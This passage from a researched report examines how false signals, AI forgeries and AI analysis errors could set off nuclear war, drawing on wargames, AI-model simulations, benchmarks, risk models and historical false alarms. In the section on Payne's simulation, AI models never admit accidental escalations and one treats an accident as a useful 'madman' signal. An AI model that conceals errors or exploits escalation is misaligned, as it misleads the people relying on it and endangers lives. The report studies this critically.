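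Vulnerability had a less direct effect. To keep their weapons usable, some teams gave lower-level commanders authority to launch them or planned to automate retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system. Under that plan, a false report of a successful cyberattack could lead to a nuclear strike even if every missile-warning sensor worked correctly. The teams learned of their vulnerability from an intelligence report, and there is no evidence that they would have acted differently if the report had been false.

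The players were generally cautious about nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, 33 per cent of teams put nuclear forces on alert and none used them. In the second, after the invasion and the neighbour's nuclear mobilisation, 81 per cent put them on alert and 9 per cent used them. When one player acting as head of government pushed to use the arsenal, the team overruled the player and removed them from the role.

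The experiment does not test the spiral itself, because nobody played the neighbour. Every team received the same second scenario whatever it had done in the first. This let the researchers compare teams, but no team had to deal with the consequences of its own alert. Only 16 per cent of players called themselves nuclear experts. The researchers also deliberately made the cyber weapon more powerful than most real ones are likely to be. In a follow-up, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider argues that the danger depends on how a country's networks are built. Highly centralised command systems encourage deliberate attack, while complex systems shared with conventional forces make inadvertent escalation more likely.

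In a separate set of games in early 2023, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* examined whether people respond differently to a rival that relies heavily on AI. CSIS, a think tank in Washington, recruited players with at least ten years of national security experience and randomly varied what they knew about the rival's use of AI. This information had no observable effect on their strategy. The result is some reassurance that the mere presence of AI would not cause panic, but it may also mean that players did not allow for the chance that a highly automated rival had acted on a machine's mistake.

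### Hidden accidents in a game between AI models

A 2026 simulation by Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, included both hidden errors and an opponent that responded, although the players were AI models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The models led two fictional nuclear powers that Payne based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models received a description of each option but not the number, from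 −95 to 1,000, that Payne used to rank it.

Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or anything above it, the program could replace that choice with an action one to three steps higher. The chance was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. The program told the model that the move had been an accident but showed the opponent only the harsher action. A large gap between a model's announcement and its action also stayed in the opponent's record as a betrayal, sometimes for ten turns or more.

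There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider telling the opponent that an escalation had been unintended, but none did. Some instead tried to benefit from their accidents. GPT-5.2 wrote that one of its accidents had opened a "madman" window, because the other side might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably.

The opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. After an accidental escalation by Claude, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude's signals had become unreliable and attributed this to a consistent bias towards escalation. Payne calls this a textbook case of the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. Jervis described a very similar pattern in human leaders.

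All-out nuclear war, the top option, occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it was told that an enemy first strike was imminent. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe choice. In one game, it had chosen a final nuclear warning, one step below all-out war. In the other, it had chosen a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, three steps below all-out war, which it described as controlled and limited to military targets.

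Payne's paper is inconsistent about these two cases. The main text explains that they were accidents, but four footnotes state that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war. The main text is probably right, since it gives the model's original choices, and both cases fit the rule that an accident could add up to three steps. Whether the model chose all-out war or reached it by accident matters more for judging the model than for judging the danger, because a model that orders several nuclear strikes has left little margin for error. Both accidents came on the last turn of their games, so they don't show how the opponent would have replied.

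Earlier turns give better evidence of how opponents respond. Payne counted 268 cases in which the opponent had a chance to respond to an action at or above the level of nuclear signalling. The opponent de-escalated in only 25 per cent of them, and in 18 per cent of those where the action was at or above limited nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession at any point in the tournament. The most accommodating action any model chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of actions.

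How far the crisis escalated depended heavily on which models played each other. In a scenario about the credibility of alliances, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities in a 16-turn game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. In the simple sequence, the two pairings would correspond to different multiples for the same dispute.

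### How far the rules produced the result

Several features of Payne's game encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the harsher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model trying to win therefore had a direct reason to choose a harsher action than its opponent. It also had little reason to admit an accident, whereas India in 2022 had a strong interest in persuading Pakistan that its missile launch had been a mistake.

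Twelve of the games had deadlines, which changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than that of the other models. In open-ended games, the median of its highest action per game was nuclear posturing. With deadlines, the median rose to threats against cities or beyond. It won none of its open-ended games against other models, but 75 per cent of those with deadlines. Payne acknowledges that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so the effects of the deadlines are hard to separate from those of the scenarios. Those scenarios were also alarming in themselves. One stated that the side that struck first would probably survive, and another that "all options must be considered".

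The most widely quoted figure, that 95 per cent of games involved tactical nuclear use, may be too high. It seems to count every action ranked at or above limited nuclear use, and two of the higher-ranked actions are threats. A game in which a model threatened cities without firing anything could therefore count as nuclear use. The finding that models misread accidents depends less on how actions are counted, but it comes from 21 games with three models, and Payne expected newer versions to replace them soon.

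### Hundreds of thousands of single decisions

Earlier experiments had suggested that language models escalate. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated suddenly and without a reliable pattern in games among invented countries. In rare cases, the models used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and were sensitive to changes in the scenario.

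*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models from American and Chinese developers, five times per model, and collected about 380,000 answers.

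In the escalation scenarios, each model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM), and nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never chose it.

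This looks very different from Payne's results, although both tests included GPT-5.2. Part of the gap comes from counting whole games rather than single decisions. An average game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 decisions. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, almost half of all games would include at least one nuclear strike. Payne's scoring and deadlines probably account for much of the rest. A model that seems restrained when it answers one question may still be dangerous in a crisis that requires dozens of decisions.

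The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Two officials who asked the same model the same question might therefore get different advice on whether to threaten nuclear force. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers.

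The models' choices depended more on which country they advised than on the sentences about pressure. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and suggesting a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries bias, because some may reflect real policy. Pakistan, for example, has threatened early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

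They still matter for spirals. If an analyst asks a model what North Korea is likely to do next, the tendencies behind these answers could lead it to predict a nuclear threat, which might make an ambiguous movement of launchers look more menacing. The benchmark did not test such predictions, give models an opponent to reply to, or let them ask for more information. It also had no answers from human experts for comparison.

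Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models, including newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne had used. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a contest against a country without nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory, and retaliation was impossible. In one scenario, the model's side was already winning easily and had no need to launch. GPT-5.2 and three other models still launched in every English run of that scenario, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent.

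When the prompt was in Japanese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never launched in that scenario, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate fell from 53 to 13 per cent. With the prompt in English, telling Claude to reason in English raised its launch rate from the original 40 per cent to 93 per cent. When it was told to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. That such a small instruction can change the results this much is a reason not to describe any model as generally hawkish or restrained.

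### From games to advice for real leaders

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating games between models as wargames. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, so games without people reveal something about the models but little about how leaders would handle a crisis. They think models may escalate because of their training texts. Writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials mostly express their doubts in private. Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible but acknowledge that nobody can see how a model weighs such material.

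The games are also weak evidence of how the models would advise leaders. Payne's models made the decisions themselves under rules that rewarded winning, whereas a real adviser answers questions from staff who can reject its answers and who care what would be left of their country after a war. Touchent presented the choice as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues add that a deployed system has its own instructions, documents and tools, and may behave differently from the bare model they tested.

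These differences could make real advice safer or more dangerous than it was in the games. A staff officer may ignore a reckless recommendation, but may also give a model an alarming and one-sided account of the crisis, much like the scenarios that pushed GPT-5.2 towards nuclear strikes. Finding out which effect is stronger would require testing complete systems with the officers who would use them.

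A model can also do harm without recommending action. When summarising the other side's moves for a commander, it may describe a stray missile as a deliberate escalation. The models in Payne's games described their opponents' accidents this way. Human analysts make this mistake too, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues measured whether humans make it less often than models. But a commander who reads such a summary may not know that a model made the judgement, just as the officers planning to board the Chinese ship apparently did not know where their intelligence had come from.

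## Estimating the risk and deciding which harms to treat as unbounded

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps from a false signal to nuclear war gives a rough estimate of the risk. Nobody has good figures for most of these steps, but even invented figures show how the risk changes when one step becomes more or less likely.

### The chain as a product

The calculation is:

chance of war per year = triggers per year × share that reach decision-makers × share of those that checks miss × share of those that prompt military action × share of those actions that lead to nuclear war

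All the numbers in this example are invented, including the 100 million deaths assumed for a nuclear war.

| Step | Starting case | More triggers, weaker checks |
|---|---|---|
| Serious triggers per year | 20 | 200 |
| Share that reach decision-makers | 5% | 5% |
| Share of those that checks miss | 10% | 20% |
| Share of those that prompt military action | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those actions that lead to nuclear war | 1% | 1% |
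| Chance of nuclear war per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Expected deaths per trigger | 500 | 1,000 |

In the starting case, one trigger a year reaches decision-makers. One every 10 years gets past the checks, one every 100 years prompts military action, and one every 10,000 years leads to nuclear war. The average is then 10,000 deaths a year, or 500 for each of the year's 20 triggers.

The figure of 500 deaths per trigger is an average. Over 10,000 years there would be 200,000 triggers, of which 199,999 would cause no nuclear war and one would kill 100 million people. Almost all the expected harm therefore comes from a very rare outcome. A government that judged forgeries by their usual results, such as an embarrassed broadcaster and some nervous investors, would miss nearly all of the danger.

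The right-hand column shows the risk if AI made forgeries ten times as common and twice as hard to catch. The annual risk rises twentyfold, to 1 in 500. Over 50 years, the chance is about 9.5 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent in the starting case. The two changes are likely to occur together, because overloaded staff miss a larger share of forgeries.

### When the steps depend on each other

Multiplying the shares gives the right answer only if each share is measured among the cases that got through all the earlier steps. An analyst may have to estimate the steps separately, for instance by using the error rate of checks on ordinary working days. The result can then be far too low, because a crisis makes several steps more likely at once.

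Suppose one of the 20 triggers each year arrives during a crisis, when every step is five times as likely as average. The other 19 arrive in calm periods, when each step is slightly less likely than average, so the averages stay the same.

| Step | Average of all triggers | 19 triggers in calm periods | 1 trigger in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches decision-makers | 5% | 3.9% | 25% |
| Checks miss it | 10% | 7.9% | 50% |
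| Prompts military action | 10% | 7.9% | 50% |
| Leads to nuclear war | 1% | 0.8% | 5% |
| Chance of war per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 320 |

The real annual risk is about 1 in 316, roughly 32 times what an analyst would get by multiplying the averages. Nearly all of it comes from the single trigger in the crisis.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD weighed evidence of an attack during the Cold War. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two of these were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a severe crisis the intelligence would already be alarming, so a false alarm from one kind of sensor could be enough. Blair added that in a crisis NORAD would treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of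 attack. These practices may have changed. If similar rules survive, a false AI-written intelligence report could supply one of the two signs needed for a high-confidence warning.

Dependence can also lower the risk. Officers who have just dealt with one forgery may be quicker to suspect the next. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, used a similar multiplication to study how smaller wars could draw great powers into fighting each other, but did not model how their pathways interact. They warn that this could make the total too low if pathways reinforce each other, or too high if a cause that appears in several pathways, such as the spread of AI, is counted more than once.

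### Models of war by false alarm

Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to estimate the probabilities in such chains, mostly for false missile warnings. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled the sequence from warning to launch using NORAD's data on false alarms. They concluded that if the superpowers adopted launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50 per cent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. The chance of such an alarm leading to war could be lower, since a leader might still refuse to launch. The estimate also leaves out how often such crises happen.

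The timing makes the figure less surprising. An alarm becomes dangerous if staff are still investigating it when the leaders' time to decide runs out. In the appendix to their paper, Barrett and colleagues list values taken largely from the 1986 study. Staff need about 3.5 minutes on average to resolve an alarm. Under launch on warning, American leaders would have about 20 minutes to decide whether to launch if the attack seemed to come from land-based missiles, but only about 3 minutes if it seemed to come from submarines.

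Barrett and colleagues assume that resolution times follow an exponential distribution, in which most alarms are resolved quickly and a few take much longer. The share still unresolved at the deadline is then e^(−deadline ÷ average time), which is 0.3 per cent for land-based missiles and about 40 per cent for submarine missiles. At the 1979 rate of 78 possible threats a year, a 30-day crisis would bring about six alarms. The chance that at least one outlasted the deadline would be about 2 per cent if they all looked like land-based missiles and 92 per cent if they all looked like submarine missiles.

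In the 1985 thesis *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, Marsh, a US Navy lieutenant, had already criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey. Sennott and Crissey counted every conference called to evaluate a possible threat as a false alarm, which was not how NORAD used the term, and assumed that retaliation would follow automatically if an alarm lasted too long. Marsh pointed out that people made decisions at each stage, and that the number of conferences had risen partly because sensors had become more sensitive and the Soviet Union was testing more missiles. But Marsh also found accidental war significantly more likely under launch on warning than under a policy of waiting for stronger evidence, so the dispute was mainly about the size of the risk.

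Barrett and colleagues built a more complete model using a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that must combine to cause an accident, which engineers also use for nuclear power stations. In their model, a false alarm passes through the three levels of American warning conference until leaders have to decide whether to launch. The alarm can occur in calm or in crisis, and its cause can be an ordinary fault or a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like an attack by the other country. They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing the inputs from ranges of values.

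| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | At least one crisis, over Cuba, in about 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Threat assessment conferences per year | 0 or 2 | American records, 1977 to 1983 |
| Chance of launch after a top-level false alarm in a calm period | 33% on average | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, with no launch |
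| The same in a crisis | 50% on average | No cases |

In a preprint of the paper, the mean estimate was a 2 per cent chance per year that the United States or Russia would launch because of a false alarm, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would never believe an alarm in a calm period, the mean fell to 1 per cent, with a range of 0.001 to 5 per cent. With the crisis inputs in the table, the two countries would spend an average of about 14 hours a year in crisis, yet those hours account for roughly half of the risk.

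The last two inputs in the table are the weakest. With no launches in n past cases, the formula gives an average estimate of 1 divided by n + 2, so one case gives a third and no cases give a half. These estimates mostly reflect a lack of evidence. If leaders actually launched after 1 per cent of top-level false alarms, the mean risk would drop from 1 in 50 a year to about 1 in 2,000. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some inputs are probably too high, but add that the model leaves out many other ways things could go wrong. They put more weight on the ranges than on any single figure.

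Barrett and colleagues also assumed that Russian procedures were equivalent to American ones. If Podvig is right that Soviet forces would have waited for nuclear explosions before launching, the Russian share of the risk could be much smaller. Their model further assumed that false alarms arrive at random, which is reasonable for alarms caused by faulty chips or sunlit clouds but not for a forgery that someone holds back until a crisis.

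In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) tried to cover every route to nuclear war, and described 14 scenarios. In six, a state deliberately strikes first because of a war or crisis, which may have escalated intentionally or inadvertently. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has already begun. They also collected 60 historical incidents, from the 1945 bombings to the 2018 false missile alert in Hawaii. They did not estimate a probability because they thought it would require too much guesswork.

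Eleven of the 14 scenarios involve a mistake, but none is specifically about deliberate deception. The false-alarm scenarios cover military exercises, non-military events, human error and technical faults. A forged warning would need a new branch, which the model allows for. A forged threat attributed to a general would probably fall under inadvertent escalation.

### Other estimates and how far they disagree

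Baum and colleagues also describe an estimate that the engineer Martin Hellman published in 2008 of the risk of nuclear war from crises like the Cuban missile crisis. Hellman estimated that events that could start such a crisis happen at a rate of 0.06 a year and that a third of them become crises. He put the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 per cent, and used the same range for the chance that this use grows into full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a probability of full-scale war between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200 a year. The figure of a third comes from only three events, so one more or one fewer would have changed it considerably.

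Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, looked back over 66 years and put the expected probability of nuclear war in that period above 50 per cent. At a constant rate, that is just over 1 per cent a year.

Surveys give lower figures. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records, on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The experts' median estimate was 5 per cent and the superforecasters' was 1 per cent.

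| Source | What the estimate covers | Approximate chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale war from a crisis like the one over Cuba | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 200 |
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch after a false alarm | 1 in 50 (range 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 14) |
| Lundgren | Any nuclear war, over 66 past years | 1 in 100 |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | 10 million or more deaths before 2045, from any cause | 1 in 400 |
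| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | The same | 1 in 2,000 |

The estimate for false alarms alone is higher than the surveyed experts' estimate for all causes combined. Both can be right only if most launches after false alarms would kill fewer than 10 million people. The experts' estimate is probably closer to the truth, because the false-alarm model assigns high probabilities to a launch where it has almost no data, although the experts lacked the same evidence.

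The surveys also provide a check on the invented numbers. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year from false signals would be about 4 per cent of the experts' estimate of total nuclear risk and 20 per cent of the superforecasters', which is believable. A risk of 1 in 500 would be most of the experts' estimate and four times the superforecasters'. Anyone who thinks AI has already made the danger that large must believe the forecasters have badly underestimated nuclear risk.

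Medians don't show how much individuals disagree. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London within a month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest. For the same study, 36 specialists and forecasters in three workshops estimated the chance of moving from each threshold in a conflict to the next, starting from hypothetical crises with 25 deaths. They could also allow for conflicts that skipped a threshold, which a simple chain of step-by-step estimates leaves out. The uncertainty was again very large, mainly because the participants disagreed about how escalation works.

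Leaders act on such estimates anyway. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies judged in autumn 2022 that Vladimir Putin was 50 per cent likely to order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Russian troops were surrounded in Kherson. This fear apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. A false report that changed such an estimate could therefore influence policy long before it caused any military movement.

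### How to read a near miss

People draw opposite conclusions from near misses, which seem to offer the evidence that wars cannot. Baum and colleagues contrast a 2014 Chatham House report, which found that several incidents had come quite close to nuclear use, with a 2017 study by the French analyst Bruno Tertrais, who argued that none had done so since the Second World War. People disagree in the same way about the Cuban missile crisis. Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* notes that the records reveal numerous chances for escalation, while a Pentagon assessment of the same operations praised an "exemplary degree of professional competence".

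Counting near misses does little to improve estimates of the risk of war. Suppose historians know of ten in 80 years. The formula that Barrett and colleagues used gives each an average estimated chance of 1 in 12 of becoming a war, so the estimated annual risk is about 1 in 96. If newly opened archives reveal 90 more from the same period, near misses become ten times as frequent, but each seems much less dangerous because 100 have passed without a war. The estimated annual risk therefore rises only to about 1 in 82.

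How each false alarm ended is better evidence. In June 1980, officers compared the false missile counts with sensors that had detected nothing and recognised the error within minutes. This safeguard worked as intended, but it didn't stop the bomber crews from starting their engines.

An alarm on 28 October 1962 is much more worrying. Radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile was about to hit Florida. According to Baum and colleagues, citing the political scientist Scott Sagan, a satellite had appeared while the operators were running a test tape of an attack. The office that should have told them about the satellite had been reassigned because of the crisis, and the radars that could have checked the report were not operating. The operators discovered the mistake when no explosion occurred. No check had caught the error in time, so the only remaining protection was that nobody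 acted on the report.

One such case is stronger evidence of fragility than dozens of alarms that ended like the one in 1980, but outsiders can rarely tell which kind an incident was. NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, and the collection of 60 incidents is skewed towards the United States because that country is relatively open about its mistakes.

### Perrow, Sagan and Wildavsky on accidents

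Since the probabilities are so uncertain, it may be easier to assess the kind of system in which an error would occur. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, the sociologist Charles Perrow classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. The parts of a complex system can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so fast that there is little time to stop and recover. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually have time to fix a mistake such as a lost form. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems with both properties, and that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity.

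In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested this theory on American nuclear weapons. He compared it with the view of researchers who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and thought that good organisation could make hazardous work very safe. The safeguards they described included backup systems, constant training and leaders who put safety first. In the records, Sagan found many dangerous incidents that the researchers' theory would not have predicted, as well as organisations that hid their mistakes or learned the wrong lessons from them. The nuclear forces had seemed to support the researchers' theory, since they had all of these safeguards and had never caused an accidental war.

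The bomber patrols near the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, show how a safeguard can create a new danger. In November 1961, Strategic Air Command (SAC) lost contact with the radar and with NORAD at the same moment. It prepared its bombers for take-off, until an American bomber over Greenland confirmed that the radar was still there. One failed telephone switch in Colorado had caused the loss of contact. SAC kept bombers flying near Thule to make this kind of check. In January 1968, one of them, carrying nuclear weapons, caught fire and crashed near the base. The weapons did not detonate, but a nuclear explosion beside the radar could have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

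None of the incidents Sagan studied led to war, so his evidence has the same weakness as all evidence from near misses. Todd La Porte, one of the researchers he criticised, also objected that his group had never claimed good organisation could rule out accidents. But Sagan showed that a clean record and several layers of protection do not prove that a system is safe, particularly when the layers can interfere with each other.

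The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people become safer mostly by trying things, making small mistakes and correcting them. He argued that a rule forbidding anything not proved safe prevents this learning and blocks technologies that would have saved lives. His argument applies to AI in warning systems. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that AI could make early warning more accurate, with fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks. A government that banned AI from these systems because of possible errors might keep a worse system.

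Trial and error works only if people survive the error and can recognise it. It works very well for most deepfakes, and broadcasters, fact-checkers and ministries have learned from a series of crude forgeries with little harm. It is unsuitable for errors that could set off a nuclear exchange, because people might not survive the first full-scale failure. Perrow and Wildavsky are therefore both right, but about different harms, and the practical problem is to tell those harms apart.

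### Three tests for a potentially unbounded harm

Three questions can do most of this sorting:

- **Reach:** can the error get to people able to take an irreversible action?
- **Time:** is there enough time to correct it before they act?
- **Reply:** can other people's responses make the damage larger?

A harm is potentially unbounded if the error can reach such people, they may have to act before anyone corrects it, and other parties' responses can make the harm worse. If any of these conditions is missing, the harm is bounded. For example, a faulty autopilot may leave no time for correction, but the harm is bounded because nobody retaliates for a crash that is plainly an accident.

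Irreversible actions have to include more than firing a weapon. A commander can order missile launchers back to their garrisons, but cannot undo the alert their departure caused on the other side.

| Incident | Reach | Time to correct | Replies could enlarge it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Israeli threat, 2016 | Pakistan's defence minister | Days | Slightly | Bounded |
| Forged picture of the US base in Bahrain, 2026 | Mostly social media users | Ample; commanders could call the base | Slightly | Bounded |
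| False Putin address, 2023 | Possibly foreign governments | Hours | Yes | Uncertain |
| False missile display, June 1980 | SAC's duty controller | Minutes | Yes | Potentially unbounded |
| False report on a Chinese ship, 2026 | Commanders with aircraft in the air | Very little by the end | Yes | Potentially unbounded |

Applying the tests takes judgement. Almost any error could conceivably reach a president, so "can" has to mean by a realistic route, such as a report that staff would normally pass upwards. The answer about time should also rest on a check that would still work under pressure. A ministry may plan to phone the supposed speaker, but during a war the lines may be down or the speaker may be in a bunker.

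A single incident should be classified by the conditions on the day it happens. Staff will keep using an AI tool when conditions change, so the tool should be classified by the most dangerous conditions in which they will use it. For example, if a chatbot summarises shipping records in peacetime and will also do so during a naval confrontation, its errors should be judged by the harm they could cause during the confrontation.

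### The wrong turn in Sarajevo

An obvious objection is that almost any event could start a war, so the label "potentially unbounded" would fit everything. The usual example is a driver's mistake. On 28 June 1914, a conspirator in Sarajevo threw a bomb at the car of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. The bomb missed him but injured others, and he later set out to visit one of the wounded. Nobody had told his driver that the route had changed, so the driver took a wrong turn. When an official told him to go back, he stopped the car close to Gavrilo Princip, another conspirator, who shot the archduke and his wife. Within six weeks, most of Europe's great powers were fighting a war that would kill roughly 20 million people.

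The damage that follows one event is a poor guide to how people should treat events of that kind. A wrong turn can help cause a world war, as the one taken by Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver in Sarajevo in 1914 may have done. But if drivers have taken ten billion wrong turns since then, which is only a guess, and that one led to 20 million deaths, the average is 0.002 deaths per wrong turn. No government could sensibly investigate each one. The example also overstates the driver's role, since several armed conspirators were in the city that day and historians still disagree about whether a war would have come anyway.

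An ordinary wrong turn fails all three tests because it does not reach anyone who commands an army, the driver can turn round, and no foreign government responds to it. The archduke's assassination, however, reached governments that could mobilise millions of men, and each mobilisation gave the next government a reason to follow. There was no false report to correct, because the archduke was dead, but the governments had a month in which they could have chosen differently.

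The driver's mistake also looks different in its setting. He was driving the heir to an empire through a city where someone had tried to kill the heir that morning. Officials had good reason to treat any confusion about the route as dangerous, even without foreseeing a world war. The tests require only what people can know beforehand about an error and its surroundings, so a disaster that follows one mistake does not put every similar mistake in the same class.

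### The same forgery in peace and in a crisis

The harm from a forged clip of a general ordering a missile attack at dawn changes from bounded to unbounded in the same way. In the quiet month, the clip may well reach the other country's defence minister, but there is time to correct it, so the harm is bounded. In the border war, commanders may act on the same clip before anyone can correct it, and the general's side will answer any attack, so all three conditions hold.

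If a war kills 100 million people, the invented figures for calm and crisis imply about 190 expected deaths from a trigger in a calm period and about 310,000 from one in a crisis, some 1,600 times as many. The calm figure is an average over all serious triggers, and the figure for a public clip that its supposed speaker can deny on television would be well below that.

Governments need to settle in advance which signs of a crisis, such as brigades leaving their bases or a hotline going unanswered, should move a forgery from one class to the other. If they wait until the clip appears, with five hours until dawn, the officers who would have to decide will also be trying to find out whether the recording is real.

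## Safeguards that can stop the chain

A false signal can lead to war only if the checks miss it, someone acts on it and the opponent's reply makes matters worse. Governments can add safeguards at each step, and even imperfect ones help. The invented calculation produced one nuclear war every 10,000 years. If safeguards halved the share of errors that get past the checks, the share of those errors that prompt military action, and the share of those actions that lead to war, it would produce one every 80,000 years. But a crisis weakens several safeguards at once, so the most valuable ones are those that still work when people are frightened and short of time.

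### Tracing a claim back to its source

Independent sensors are the best protection against false missile data, as the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 showed. These sensors don't help judge what a general has told his staff or what a ship is carrying. For a written report, the nearest equivalent is a record of which statements came from an AI system and what evidence supports each one.

Suppose a report says a ship is carrying nuclear components, but the shipping manifest lists only vacuum pumps. A label could mark the claim as a chatbot's inference and link it to the manifest, where an officer would see the error. Officials did a similar check on the report about the Chinese ship, but only after aircraft had taken off.

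Once AI has helped write nine reports in ten, a general AI warning at the top of each gives the reader almost no information, so the label has to be attached to the particular claim. Someone also has to open the cited source, because a chatbot can cite a real document that does not support its claim. Checking 30 claims at four minutes each would take two hours, but staff with less time can still check the one claim on which the operation depends.

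Forged messages need a different check, such as a digital signature. The sender's software uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and anyone can test the code with a matching public key. If a forger changes one word, the test fails. Cameras and editing software can attach similar signatures to pictures and video. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, urges public agencies to publish images with these signatures, but notes that social media platforms have barely adopted them.

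If the president's office signed everything it released, a missing signature would help expose a fake televised address. Signatures would do little about the clip of the general in the hypothetical border war if it purports to be a leaked recording, because nobody would expect a leak to be signed. They may also fail if hackers take over the official channel, as happened with the Ukrainian alert app in November 2026, because the system may sign whatever the hackers send.

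### The Hawaii missile alert of 2018

An official message can also be authentic but wrong. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii showed a false warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. Six weeks earlier, North Korea had tested a missile that could probably reach any part of the United States, so the warning was easy to believe.

There was no missile. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the American alert system, found that a supervisor at the state's emergency management agency had started an unannounced drill during a shift change. The drill's recorded message included the word "exercise" but also the sentence "this is not a drill". One officer mistook the drill for a real attack and sent the alert. The software required confirmation only from that same officer.

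The agency learned from the US military within minutes that nobody had launched a missile. It posted a denial on social media after about 13 minutes, but the correction did not reach people's phones until 38 minutes after the alert, at 8:45. The agency had a missile warning ready to send but no retraction, so staff had to write one and ask federal officials about using the alert system for it. The governor, David Ige, also learned early on that the alarm was false, but he did not know his Twitter password.

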